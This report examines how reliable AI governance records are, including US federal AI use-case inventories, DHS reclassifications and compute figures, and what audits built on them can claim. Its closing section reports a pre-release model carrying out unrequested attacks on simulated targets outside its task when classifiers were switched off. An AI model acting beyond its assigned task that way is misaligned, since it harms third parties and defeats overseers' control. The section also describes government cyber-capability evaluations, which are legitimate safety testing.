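# The accuracy of deployment and compute records in AI governance, and of the audits that rely on them

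## What the records are and why audits depend on them

AI governance covers the laws, standards and company policies that guide how organisations build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it depends on basic facts about quantity and place. One law applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, an export rule covers only certain chips going to certain countries, and a disclosure duty covers only systems that an agency actually uses. To apply such rules, people need to know which AI systems are running, how much computation trained them, where the chips are and who works on them. Officials and auditors seldom check these facts directly. They usually rely on records that others keep, and those records may be late, incomplete or wrong.

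Lists of systems in use are the most familiar of these records. Government bodies publish use-case inventories of the AI systems they use or plan to use, which legislators, watchdog offices and reporters read. US federal agencies publish theirs once a year. Companies keep lists of the models and versions they run for customers, but mostly don't share them outside the company.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are easily confused with FLOP/s, a measure of speed. The developer calculates the figure itself because nobody else observed the training run. Regulators use it where a law sets a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. In the European Union, a developer whose model meets the threshold has two weeks to notify regulators.

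Records of chips are spread across several organisations. Exporters apply for licences, shippers write customs documents, and data centres keep inventories of their machines. Export-control officials try to combine these records. Records of people are the least standardised. Employers keep staff lists, and security teams keep lists of who may open which files, including a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves). An auditor might use these lists to check whether a safety team has the staff the company claims, or to find out who could have copied a file.

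Much of this is administrative data, which an organisation holds because it administers something, such as licences, shipments or a payroll, and not because an auditor asked for it. One advantage is that the clerk who typed the shipping form probably had no audit in mind. The drawback is that the data may not measure what the auditor needs to know. A licence shows that an official permitted a shipment, but not whether the chips are now in the building named on the form. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, addresses this problem in *Assessing Data Reliability* (2019). Under that guidance, auditors ask whether the data are valid measures of what the audit sets out to study, as well as whether they are complete and accurate enough.

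An audit is an examination by someone other than the record keeper, and it ends in a stated finding. Verification means checking a claim against evidence that the claimant does not control. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose regular outside audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, and give a training compute figure as their example of something to verify. An auditor who rechecks the arithmetic behind a developer's figure and signs a report has carried out an audit of sorts, but has not verified the figure in this sense, because the evidence came from the developer.

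Brundage and colleagues also grade audits by how much the auditors take on trust. They describe four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and at the highest they could rule out material deception. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the first level, want the companies closest to the state of the art to reach the second in the near term, and judge the top two not yet feasible. Audits of frontier developers therefore currently depend largely on records that the developers supply.

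### Missing, stale and false entries

Coverage is the share of items that should be in a record that actually are. If an agency runs 1,000 AI systems and its register has entries for 800, coverage is 80%. An entry is stale if it was correct when made but no longer is, and false if it was never correct, whether by mistake or deliberately.

A stale entry and a false one look the same in a record, and GAO treats both as problems of accuracy, which it defines as the extent to which recorded data reflect the underlying information. The difference matters when an auditor tries to find them. One common test is to trace an entry back to its source document. This catches typing errors, but it misses stale entries, because the document is as old as the entry, and lies whose author also forged the document. To find a stale entry, the auditor has to examine the system as it is today.

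An audit that tests only the entries in a record cannot find the missing ones. Suppose a city lists 40 AI systems, and an auditor visits all 40 and finds each one as described. The auditor has still learned nothing about the parking department's chatbot, which nobody entered. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies in the United States. Its standard on sampling, *AS 2315*, states that an auditor cannot detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, and has to sample from a source that includes the omitted items. For example, an auditor can use shipping documents to find sales a company never booked, and later cash payments to find debts it never booked. To find unlisted AI systems, an auditor might start from software invoices, cloud bills or network traffic.

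### Why auditors test what the audited body hands them

Both American rulebooks forbid auditors to accept the client's data without checking it, even if the report says they did so. GAO holds that attributing data to its source does not excuse the auditor from assessing it. Under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence, an auditor who uses information that the company produced should test its accuracy and completeness, or test the company's controls over them. Controls are the company's own checks, such as a rule that a second person reviews each entry.

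An auditor's opinion is useful to outsiders because it adds evidence to the company's word. If the auditor computes a finding from a company spreadsheet that nobody tested, the finding still rests on the company's word alone. The PCAOB therefore generally treats evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company as more reliable than evidence from inside it, and evidence the auditor obtains directly as more reliable than evidence obtained second-hand. Asking the company's staff is never sufficient by itself. If two sources conflict, the auditor must do the further work needed to resolve the conflict.

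Outside documents such as bank statements and customer orders can also reach the auditor as electronic files from the client, and they may have changed on the way. For audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, a newer paragraph of the standard requires auditors to understand where such information came from and how the company handled it, and to test it (PCAOB, 2025). A cloud provider's usage statement would raise the same problem if an AI developer forwarded it to its auditor.

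PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) lists the testing of accuracy and completeness among the common areas of deficiency that its staff raised with audit firms in 2021 and 2022. Financial auditors have these problems despite detailed rules and inspections, so auditors of AI companies, who work in a much newer field, are unlikely to do better.

Neither the PCAOB nor GAO expects an ordinary audit to expose a careful forger. The PCAOB says that auditors need not be experts in authenticating documents, and the government standards that GAO reprints let auditors accept records as genuine unless they have reason to believe otherwise. This kind of testing is good at catching careless mistakes, but to catch deliberate deception the auditor needs evidence from a source the record keeper cannot tamper with.

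Auditors have a standard way of reasoning about how much testing is enough. PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines audit risk as the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on statements that contain a material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to matter. Three things have to go wrong for that to happen. Inherent risk is how prone a claim is to material error before anyone checks it. Control risk is the chance that the organisation's own controls fail to prevent or catch the error in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures miss it too. Auditors commonly write the relation as a product:

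audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

In an example from the sampling standard, an auditor accepts an audit risk of 5%, sets inherent risk at its maximum of 1, and believes the company's controls would catch about half of the errors that matter, so control risk is 0.5. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 / (1 × 0.5), or 10%. If the controls would catch none of those errors, control risk is 1 and detection risk can be at most 5%, which requires more testing.

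The same reasoning applies to AI records. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an agency's inventory leaves out an important system, and the inherent risk is 0.5. Nobody at the agency checks the inventory against anything else, so control risk is 1. If the auditor examines only the systems on the list, detection risk is also 1, because no test of listed systems can reveal an unlisted one. Audit risk is then 50%, the same as before the audit began. If the auditor also searches the agency's purchase records, and that search would find four in five omissions, detection risk falls to 0.2 and audit risk to 10%.

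The PCAOB warns that the formula does not include every relevant factor, and according to a footnote, it assumes that "nonsampling risk" is negligible. Nonsampling risk includes the risk of choosing a procedure that cannot achieve its purpose. The standard gives the example of an auditor who confirms recorded receivables to look for unrecorded ones (an amended version of that paragraph takes effect on 15 December 2026). Choosing the wrong procedure is the main risk when a register has poor coverage. An auditor who fills in the formula by rote and draws a large sample from the list can report a low risk while missing everything that is not on the list.

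### How a record ages

Staleness is the only fault in a record that can be predicted by calculation, at least roughly. The useful formula comes from a paper about search engines, *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness* (Cho and Garcia-Molina, 2000). Cho and Garcia-Molina kept a local copy of some 42 million web pages and wanted to know how often a program had to revisit the pages to keep the copy current. A register of AI systems is a similar kind of copy, because the systems change but their entries stay the same until someone updates them.

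Record lag is the time between a change in the world and the change in the record that should show it. Suppose that changes to a system arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per day, that a single change makes the entry wrong, and that someone refreshes the entry every T days. Just after a refresh the entry is correct. The chance that it is still correct t days later is the chance that no change has arrived in that time, which is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the whole interval from 0 to T gives the expected share of time for which the entry is current:

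(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ e^(−λt) dt = (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

Only the product λT, the average number of changes between two refreshes, matters. If a system changes every 90 days on average, λ = 1/90 per day.

| Refresh interval | λT | Share of time the entry is wrong | Chance it is wrong just before the next refresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 4.06 | 76% | 98% |
| Every quarter (90 days) | 1.00 | 37% | 63% |
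| Every fortnight | 0.16 | 7% | 14% |

In the quarterly row, the record keeper updates as often as the system changes, yet the entry is still wrong more than a third of the time. Cho and Garcia-Molina explain that random changes come at uneven intervals, so some refresh periods contain two and others none, and each change has to wait for the next refresh to be recorded. They calculate that keeping 80% of entries current requires refreshes about twice as often as changes, which here means every 41 days or so. By their formula for how far a copy has fallen behind, a yearly refresh leaves the entry about 114 days behind on average, counting the days when it is correct as zero.

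Refreshing at regular intervals also helps. If the quarterly entry were refreshed just as often on average but at haphazard times, it would be current only 50% of the time instead of 63%. A register that officials update irregularly is therefore current less of the time than its average refresh rate would suggest.

One of their results should worry anyone who grades a register by the percentage of entries that are up to date. They took five items that change one, two, three, four and five times a day, allowed five refreshes a day among them, and solved for the schedule that keeps the largest share current. The best schedule never refreshes the fastest-changing item, because each refresh would keep it correct for so little time. An agency that tried to maximise the same score for its AI register could score higher by neglecting its most frequently updated systems, which may be the ones an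 auditor most wants to see. If the aim is instead to keep the average lag short, the best schedule refreshes all five about equally often, and the fastest-changing slightly more.

The formula assumes that changes follow a Poisson process, meaning they arrive independently at a constant average rate. It also assumes that all entries share the same rate, that the interval between refreshes is fixed, and that refreshes are instant and correct. To test the Poisson assumption, Cho and Garcia-Molina crawled about 720,000 pages on 270 popular sites every day from February to June 1999, and the gaps between changes matched the prediction well. They acknowledge that daily visits could not separate several changes within a day. Four months was also too short to catch pages that rarely change.

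That evidence is about web pages, and AI systems may well behave differently. A company that released a new version exactly every 90 days would violate the Poisson assumption. A quarterly register would then be right nearly all the time if it were refreshed the day after each release, and wrong nearly all the time if it were refreshed the day before. Uneven rates also change the estimate. If half of the systems never change and the other half change every 45 days on average, the mean rate is the same as before, but a yearly refresh leaves about 44% of entries wrong instead of 76%. The 76% is best read as an illustration for systems that all change at a similar pace.

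Audit findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can be right when the auditor reaches it and partly misleading days or weeks later. If a system changes every 90 days on average, the chance that it is still in the state the auditor examined is about 86% after two weeks and 72% after a month. Brundage and colleagues recommend that findings state the conditions under which they hold and expire automatically when a key condition no longer holds, and that continuous monitoring cover the parts that change fastest.

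### What an audit of a partial register can claim

These faults compound, and their effect on an audit finding is easy to underestimate. The agency in the earlier invented example has 1,000 live systems. Its register covers 800 of them, but 200 of those entries are stale, so it describes only 600 systems (60%) correctly. An auditor examines these 600 and finds 12 (2%) at fault.

The audit can only place the agency's fault rate between 1.2% and 41.2%. The auditor knows of 12 faulty systems and knows nothing about 400 of the agency's 1,000. If all 400 are fine, the rate is 12 in 1,000, and if all 400 are at fault, it is 412 in 1,000. The audit gives no reason to favour any figure in that range. In general, if the register correctly describes a share d of the live systems and the audit finds a share p of those at fault, the true rate lies between dp and dp + (1 − d).

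The gap between the two ends of the range is 1 − d, here 40 percentage points, and it does not depend on how carefully the auditor worked or how large the sample was. The PCAOB gives the example of an auditor who samples 60 items, finds no deviations, and may conclude that there is an acceptably low risk of a true rate above 5%. That conclusion is sound for the population the auditor sampled. But if that population contains only 60% of the agency's systems, the rate across the agency could still be as high as 43%.

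Updating the stale entries helps because a stale entry at least shows that the system exists. If the auditor tracks down those 200 systems and finds 20 of them at fault, the range narrows to between 3.2% and 23.2%. The remaining 20 points of uncertainty come from the 200 systems with no entry, which the auditor can find only through a source outside the register.

A yearly refresh makes the range of possible fault rates much wider. If coverage stays at 80% and each system changes every 90 days on average, the register correctly describes only about 19% of live systems at a typical moment. If an audit finds 2% of those systems at fault, the true rate across all live systems could be anywhere from 0.4% to 81%.

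These are worst-case bounds, and the true figure will usually fall well inside them. An auditor who wants to report a single figure can assume that the unlisted systems resemble the listed ones, which gives 2%. That assumption can be reasonable, for instance if a clerk lost a random page of the list, but it is much harder to defend if an office left a system off because it expected questions about it.

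## Government registers of AI systems in use

The US federal inventory of AI uses began in December 2020, when President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, which told federal agencies to list their current and planned uses of AI that were unclassified and nonsensitive. Two years later, Congress required the lists by law in the Advancing American AI Act. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report on generative AI in the agencies, the lists were meant to make government more transparent, help agencies coordinate and promote lawful use. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) now sets the questions each year and collects the answers.

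### What an entry contains and what agencies leave out

Each entry in the inventory describes a use of AI rather than a system. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to carry out its mission, so one chatbot that serves three purposes could have three entries. In the 2025 cycle, an entry had up to 23 fields, including the purpose of the use, the bureau responsible, the vendor, the start date, whether personal information is involved, and the stage (pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired). The form has no field for the model or its version.

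Legal duties depend on the field in which the agency marks whether a use is high-impact. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Some kinds of use are presumed high-impact, but an agency can examine one and enter it as "presumed high-impact but determined not". For high-impact uses that are fully deployed, nine more fields cover safeguards such as testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, and a way for people to appeal. OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to put the required safeguards in place or stop the use.

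Agency staff fill in the form themselves once a year, and OMB encourages them to update the public version in between. For 2025, agencies had to send their entries to OMB by 22 December 2025 and publish them by 28 January 2026. An entry could therefore be five weeks old when it was published, and a tool that went live in January might not appear for another year. OMB promised to review the submissions against the required fields, which can catch missing answers but can't confirm that the answers given are true.

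The list also omits a lot by design. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies don't take part, and other agencies leave out AI in national security systems and most basic or applied research. Agencies report twenty common commercial uses, such as drafting documents, writing code and summarising reports, in a short collective list, where they can enter a use once even if many offices have it. Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, has said that more than three quarters of the large agencies gave at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees in 2025. Much of that chatbot use could appear as only a few entries in the collective list.

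Agencies may also withhold from the public version anything that the law exempts from disclosure. They are not allowed to withhold information to avoid embarrassment or to hide inefficiency or a breach of the law, but outsiders can't easily check the reason for an omission they can't see. Agencies must list a retired use as retired in one inventory, and can then drop it. OMB requires a unique identifier for each use, which would let readers follow it from year to year, but it allows agencies to delete that column before they publish.

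### GAO's audit of the first inventories

The fullest outside examination of these lists is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 12 December 2023. It covered 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty reported a total of 1,241 uses, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration said they had none. GAO compared each inventory with the written instructions agencies had received, ran electronic tests for obvious errors such as blanks and duplicates, and questioned agency officials. Five of the twenty agencies that reported uses had given complete information for every use they listed.

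| Problem | Agencies | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields left blank | 13 | 346 entries had no life-cycle stage |
| A life-cycle stage that was not among the options | 9 | 151 entries |
| Research uses that the instructions excluded | 9 | 277 entries |
| Uses that the agency later decided were not AI | 2 | 15 entries at the State Department alone |
| Duplicate entries | 4 | 8 entries had matching names and summaries |

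The form caused some of these errors. The Department of Veterans Affairs entered "FDA approved" as a life-cycle stage because none of the options fitted its medical tools and the form had no "other". The State Department included research projects because it expected them to go into use later. The US Agency for International Development's error was a staff mistake.

Blank fields limited GAO's conclusions the most. Agencies described about 200 uses as already in operation but gave no stage for another 346, so the true number in operation could have been above 500, even if every other entry was right. The inventory therefore could not establish how many AI systems the government was running in 2022.

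The five agencies with complete data were Education, Justice, the National Science Foundation, the Office of Personnel Management and the Social Security Administration. Together they account for 19 of the 1,241 uses in GAO's data table, or 1.5%. Short inventories are easier to complete than long ones like NASA's, which had 390 entries. Justice, which includes the FBI, listed four uses, and GAO's tests could show that all four entries were complete but not whether Justice had left any out. Every test started from entries that agencies had submitted, so GAO found hundreds that didn't belong on the lists but had little chance of finding any that were missing.

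In 2021, GAO asked agencies with law enforcement officers about facial recognition. Twenty of them owned or used such systems, and most did not track the ones that belonged to others, such as state governments or companies. An agency can't list a system in a register if it doesn't know its staff are using it. GAO recommended that 13 agencies start tracking these systems, and ten had done so by November 2023.

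GAO judged the data reliable enough to describe the inventories, but warned that oversight based on them could rest on faulty data. The data were also old by the time GAO published, more than 14 months after fiscal year 2022 ended on 30 September 2022. An inventory entry changes less often than the software it describes, because it records the system's purpose and stage but not its version. Even if purpose and stage changed only once every two years on average, the ageing formula from the previous section implies that about 45% of the entries were out of date by publication. The inventories also predated most of the government's generative AI. GAO's 2025 report counted 32 generative uses at 11 agencies in 2023 and 282 a year later.

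GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report on the Department of Homeland Security's use of AI for cybersecurity, found that the department did not verify whether it had characterised each use correctly in its public inventory. This is more serious than a blank field because it puts the department's control risk (the risk that its own checks fail to prevent or catch an error) close to 1.

DHS sent GAO its 2023 inventory in March 2024, and GAO found that gaps remained. In notes from 2024, GAO's recommendation tracker showed that all fifteen agencies still had open inventory recommendations. In February 2026, GAO found that DHS's January 2026 inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026).

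### Why the totals jump from year to year

The combined federal list grew from about 700 entries for 2023 to 2,133 for 2024, partly because the record improved. *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way*, from the federal technology news site FedScoop, describes the early inventories as full of inconsistencies, delays and errors. It credits the Biden administration's efforts to improve the process for much of the change in 2024, and attributes some of the yearly changes purely to better reporting. More agencies also took part. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 21 agencies in the 2023 list, and the 2024 list had 41.

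Holding the group of agencies constant helps separate the two effects. The 11 agencies in GAO's 2025 report went from 571 uses to 1,110, a rise of 94%, compared with 205% in the combined list. Their growth was probably faster than average, since GAO chose agencies that had reported generative AI. The 94% rise isn't a clean measure of adoption either, because officials at NASA and the Department of Energy told GAO that a clearer definition of research had reduced their totals that year.

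NASA's counts show how much a definition can matter. The agency reported 390 uses to OMB for fiscal year 2022, disclosed 18 for 2024 and then 425 for 2025. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a NASA spokeswoman said the latest jump did not reflect a major change in the agency's strategy or actual use. She said NASA had added research uses after changes in the reporting requirements and feedback on its previous list. These additions made science the most common category in the federal inventory. Valerie Wirtschafter, who worked on the Brookings analysis, said the government's growth probably came from both better reporting and new uses, and also from NASA.

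The 2025 inventory, the most recent complete cycle, was published by OMB on 14 April 2026 and lists 3,611 uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports an increase of 105% over 2024, while Brookings reports 69%. Both calculations are correct, but they start from different versions of the 2024 list. FedScoop reports that this list started at about 1,700 uses, because several agencies missed the deadline, and reached 2,133 after updates. Government Executive measured the growth from 1,757, apparently the early count, and Brookings from the later one. If so, roughly one in six entries in the updated 2024 list was missing when OMB first published it. New inventories are likely to grow in the same way, so comparing one with the previous year's updated list can understate the increase.

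Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the 3,611 uses, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The rest were still in preparation or already retired, so 3,611 is not a count of AI systems now running.

Agencies marked 445 of the 2025 uses as high-impact, and Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed ones lacked some required information about safeguards. FedScoop counted another 110 uses in the "determined not" class. Many agencies justified that classification by saying that the AI's output was not the principal basis for a decision. Wirtschafter calls that test extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether an output is the principal basis when a person also weighs it. She would ask whether the AI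 is part of the decision process at all.

Brookings also tried to find out whether agencies had used the new test to take older systems out of the stricter class. The lists it had lacked usable identifiers, so it matched entries by agency and name, and could match just over 1,000 between 2024 and 2025. Of the matched entries that had carried the Biden administration's equivalent of the high-impact label, 85% were still labelled high-impact. Agencies downgraded 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and upgraded eight. So there was no mass reclassification among the matched entries. But the comparison would have missed any entry that an agency renamed, which makes the 85% weaker evidence.

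### Homeland Security's revision of July 2026

DHS published its 2025 inventory on the deadline, 28 January 2026. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, counted 51 active high-impact uses, 108 that were not high-impact, and 46 that DHS had presumed to be high-impact but determined were not. Across the entire government, 110 uses fell into that last class.

OMB's guidance required agencies to update their inventories, as appropriate, to reflect the 3 April deadline for safeguards. DHS posted its update in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* compared the new version with the January one, entry by entry. These are the changes that matter most for an audit:

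| Tool | What DHS changed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity (Customs and Border Protection) | From high-impact to "determined not"; answers about safeguards erased | None |
| License Plate Capture and Analysis (Immigration and Customs Enforcement, ICE) | From deployed back to pilot; safeguard fields erased | None |
| Real-Time Language Translation Services (ICE) | From pre-deployment to deployed, with a start date of June 2025 | Not reported |
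| AskTSA (Transportation Security Administration) | Entry deleted; the tool had been in use since December 2024 | None |
| Consular Consolidated Database | From high-impact to "determined not" | Output is not a principal basis for any decision |
| Answer Engine (Transportation Security Administration) | Raised to high-impact; safeguards described | None |

The translation tool is the clearest case of a public record lagging behind deployment. ICE uses it in immigration interviews, where a wrong translation could cause someone to lose their case. If the July date is right, the tool had been live for about seven months when DHS published the January inventory, which still listed it as pre-deployment. The entry would then have been wrong from the start, rather than becoming outdated later. The public record caught up after thirteen months.

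OMB's form has a single field for the day a use "became operational or the pilot's start date", so June 2025 could be the start of a trial. The January entry would still have been wrong, because OMB reserves pre-deployment for uses in development or acquisition, and a trial should have been listed as a pilot. The same ambiguity affects the licence plate tool, which DHS says became operational in September 2025 but now calls a pilot. Either DHS scaled the tool back, or the tool had been a pilot all along and the January entry was wrong, or only the label has changed. An auditor could settle the matter with usage logs, but not from the inventory alone.

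The erased fields troubled critics most. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said of the traveller identity tool that Customs and Border Protection "had previously done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it". He pointed out that the department's records become less detailed when it decides that a system is less risky than it thought, which is the decision that most needs explaining. His colleague Quinn Anex-Ries asked what had happened between April and July to the uses that previously had no information about safeguards. Under OMB's rules, DHS should have stopped any deployed high-impact uses that did not meet their requirements on 3 April.

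DHS's changes can reasonably be defended, although the department did not answer FedScoop's request for comment. OMB asks about safeguards only for uses that are both high-impact and fully deployed, so the fields no longer applied once DHS had moved a tool out of either class. The form did not require DHS to delete its earlier answers, but a clerk who cleared them could have been following the instructions as written. The licence plate answers had all read "in-progress" anyway. Agencies may also remove entries that no longer meet the criteria for inclusion, which could explain why AskTSA was removed. DHS also revised its list in the middle of the year, which the Justice Department had not done. Bowman credited DHS for this and praised the new translation entry for naming the vendor, the risks and the steps taken to reduce them. Anex-Ries thought other agencies could learn from the attempt.

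An auditor working from the January version in spring 2026 could have concluded that DHS had filled in the required fields, as GAO reportedly found in February. The auditor could also have listed the tools whose safeguards DHS described as unfinished and used that list to choose what to inspect after 3 April. But the auditor could not have concluded from that version that DHS had recorded every deployed high-impact tool as deployed and high-impact. No sample of deployed tools would have included the translation tool, because its entry put it in the wrong group.

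The July version would also have misled an auditor who lacked the January file, because it didn't show that the traveller identity tool had once been high-impact, that its safeguards had been on record, or that AskTSA had existed. The simplest remedy is to keep and date every version. The Environmental Protection Agency does some of this on its AI inventory page (EPA, 2026), which gives the date of first release, 10 February 2026, beside the current file of 4 May. OMB could also require a one-line reason for each reclassification or deletion.

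The dispute over labels continued into the autumn. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, argues that DHS keeps tools out of the strictest class by pointing to the person who reviews the output, and that this defence is fallacious. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, conclude that DHS and ICE have not met even the current administration's minimal transparency standards. All three write as critics of the department, and Froude works for Democracy Forward, an advocacy group. But their objection points to a weakness in the audit trail, because the agency that judges whether a use is high-impact is also the one that would bear the extra duties.

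The high-impact label has mattered more inside DHS since September 2026. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a revised directive requires human oversight for high-impact uses, whereas the previous version required it for AI that affected safety or rights and for AI in significant or final decisions. The directive also lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its list of prohibited uses, if the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy and the officer documents the reasons. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Bowman objects that the officer can do this without telling Congress or the public. An auditor would now need the waivers as well as the inventory to know which rules applied to a tool.

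### Checking a register from outside

Other sources sometimes reveal what a register lacks. The FBI's part of the January 2026 inventory listed 50 AI uses. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reports that the bureau's chief AI officer, Katie Noyes, told a conference later that year that it had 139 approved uses. These figures don't establish what share of the FBI's AI the inventory covered, because some approved uses may not be running yet, some may be too sensitive to publish, and many may have been approved after January. An FBI spokesperson said that the additional approvals would appear in the next annual inventory. An auditor with the authority to see both the internal and public lists could determine why they differ.

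Entries can also disappear from one year to the next. FedScoop found the FBI's use of Amazon Rekognition, a commercial image recognition service, in the 2023 inventory but not in the Justice Department's 2024 list. A simple test of any register, which anyone can do for free, is to compare it with the previous year's version and ask what happened to each missing entry.

Reporters sometimes reveal an AI system before it appears in a government register. 404 Media first reported on Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration agents use to compare faces and fingerprints with government records. According to FedScoop, DHS added the app to its inventory in January 2026 and gave May 2025 as the month its agencies began using it. This lag of about eight months may not have broken any rules, because the inventory is yearly.

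Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside each department, can examine the documents that an inventory entry depends on. The inspector general for tax administration examined five deployed high-impact uses at the Internal Revenue Service, which had 225 AI uses in its inventory in December 2025. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that two of the five had no documented impact assessment and that the assessments for the other three followed older guidance. Only one had documented data quality tests, although staff said they had made such checks on all five. These results reveal little about the other 220 uses, because the sample was small and all five uses involved selecting tax returns for examination. But the inspector general learned more about those five than the inventory could have shown, because the evidence was in the project files.

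None of these checks estimates what share of an agency's AI uses the register covers. For that, an auditor needs a source outside the register. The inventory form already has a field for whether a use has an authorisation to operate, the security approval an agency gives its computer systems. The auditor could take the agency's list of authorisations, or its contracts, pick out the systems that contain AI and look for each one in the inventory.

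Suppose an agency's register lists 60 AI systems. An auditor searches the agency's contracts and finds 40 AI systems, 20 of which are in the register. The register therefore covers 20/40, or 50%, of the systems found in the contracts. If purchased systems are about as likely to be registered as any others, the agency has roughly 60/0.5 = 120 systems. That estimate is too low if purchased systems are better documented than those built in-house. If one office deliberately kept its contracts out of the register, the estimate for the other offices is too high. Either way, the auditor knows that at least 20 systems are missing and can name those 20.

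In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, the Dutch counterpart of GAO, asked central government organisations which AI systems they were using and found only a small minority of those systems in the country's public algorithm register. It relied on what the organisations chose to report, so it too could have missed systems. But it could estimate what share of the systems in use were registered, which GAO could not do with its 2023 method.

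In the United Kingdom, public bodies use a template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, to publish a record for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that deals with the public directly. The records are narrower in scope than the American entries and can be more informative about a single tool. Because each body writes its own records, an auditor measuring coverage would still need a separate count of the tools, like the one the Dutch auditors had.

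## Which model was tested and which model is running

An agency could list every chatbot it uses and still leave an auditor unsure what any of them was running. Adding the model's name to the federal inventory form would only partly solve this, because developers change a good deal about a model without changing its name. A running model's behaviour depends on its weights, instructions, safeguards and serving software (the programs that turn the weights into answers on particular chips), which together make up its deployed configuration.

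During training, a developer saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, and may test one checkpoint and release another. Whoever runs the model may then quantise the weights, storing each number with fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to run and slightly changes its answers. Routing software sends each request to one of many servers, which may have different settings. The operator also writes a system prompt, instructions that the model receives before the user's message. In May 2025 xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, after which Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions.

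OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes three layers of safeguards for its models: refusals trained into the model, classifiers (separate programs that look for misuse), and detection after the fact. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights, so OpenAI could change the other two without altering the model.

An auditor can identify a file of weights by its hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if any part of the file changes. A hash would reveal some differences between the tested model and the running model but miss others.

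| What can change under one name | Example | Would a hash of the weights reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Yes |
| Compression | Llama models run by cloud companies, 2024 | Yes, if someone hashes the weights as loaded |
| Routing | Claude Sonnet 4, 2025 | Only if the servers hold different weights |
| Serving software | Claude Haiku 3.5, 2025 | No |
| Instructions | Grok, 2025 | No |
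| Safeguards | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, 2026 | Only those trained into the weights |

### Tests of one version, use of another

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined Claude Mythos Preview twice in the spring of 2026. Its developer, Anthropic, had given the model only to selected partners because of its skill at hacking. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts, and never completed "Cooling Tower", a simulation involving industrial equipment. AISI then received a newer checkpoint, which completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

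Each checkpoint had only ten attempts at "The Last Ones", so the newer one's better result could be luck. If the two were equally good and the nine successes fell at random among the twenty attempts, the newer checkpoint would get at least six of them about 18% of the time. The "Cooling Tower" result makes luck a less likely explanation, and so does Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. On that index, the early version scored close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the later one was about seven months ahead of the trend.

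Epoch AI also explains that the shared name led some commentators to argue that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. They were partly right, because they were citing scores from the early version. Anthropic had given partners the stronger version on 7 April, so AISI's first published results described a weaker model than the one in use, and AISI did not mention in that first account that there were two versions. An auditor who relied on it would have reported AISI's findings correctly but underestimated the deployed model.

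Models with different names sometimes have the same weights. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, are one model with different safeguards. An auditor can count a test of the underlying model's skill for both, but can't use a test of what Fable 5.1 refuses to determine what Mythos 5.1 refuses.

Evaluators also switch safeguards off on purpose. OpenAI has confirmed that AISI disabled the cyber classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol in one evaluation to measure underlying capability. AISI did the same with OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that with the classifiers off, a pre-release Astra carried out an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

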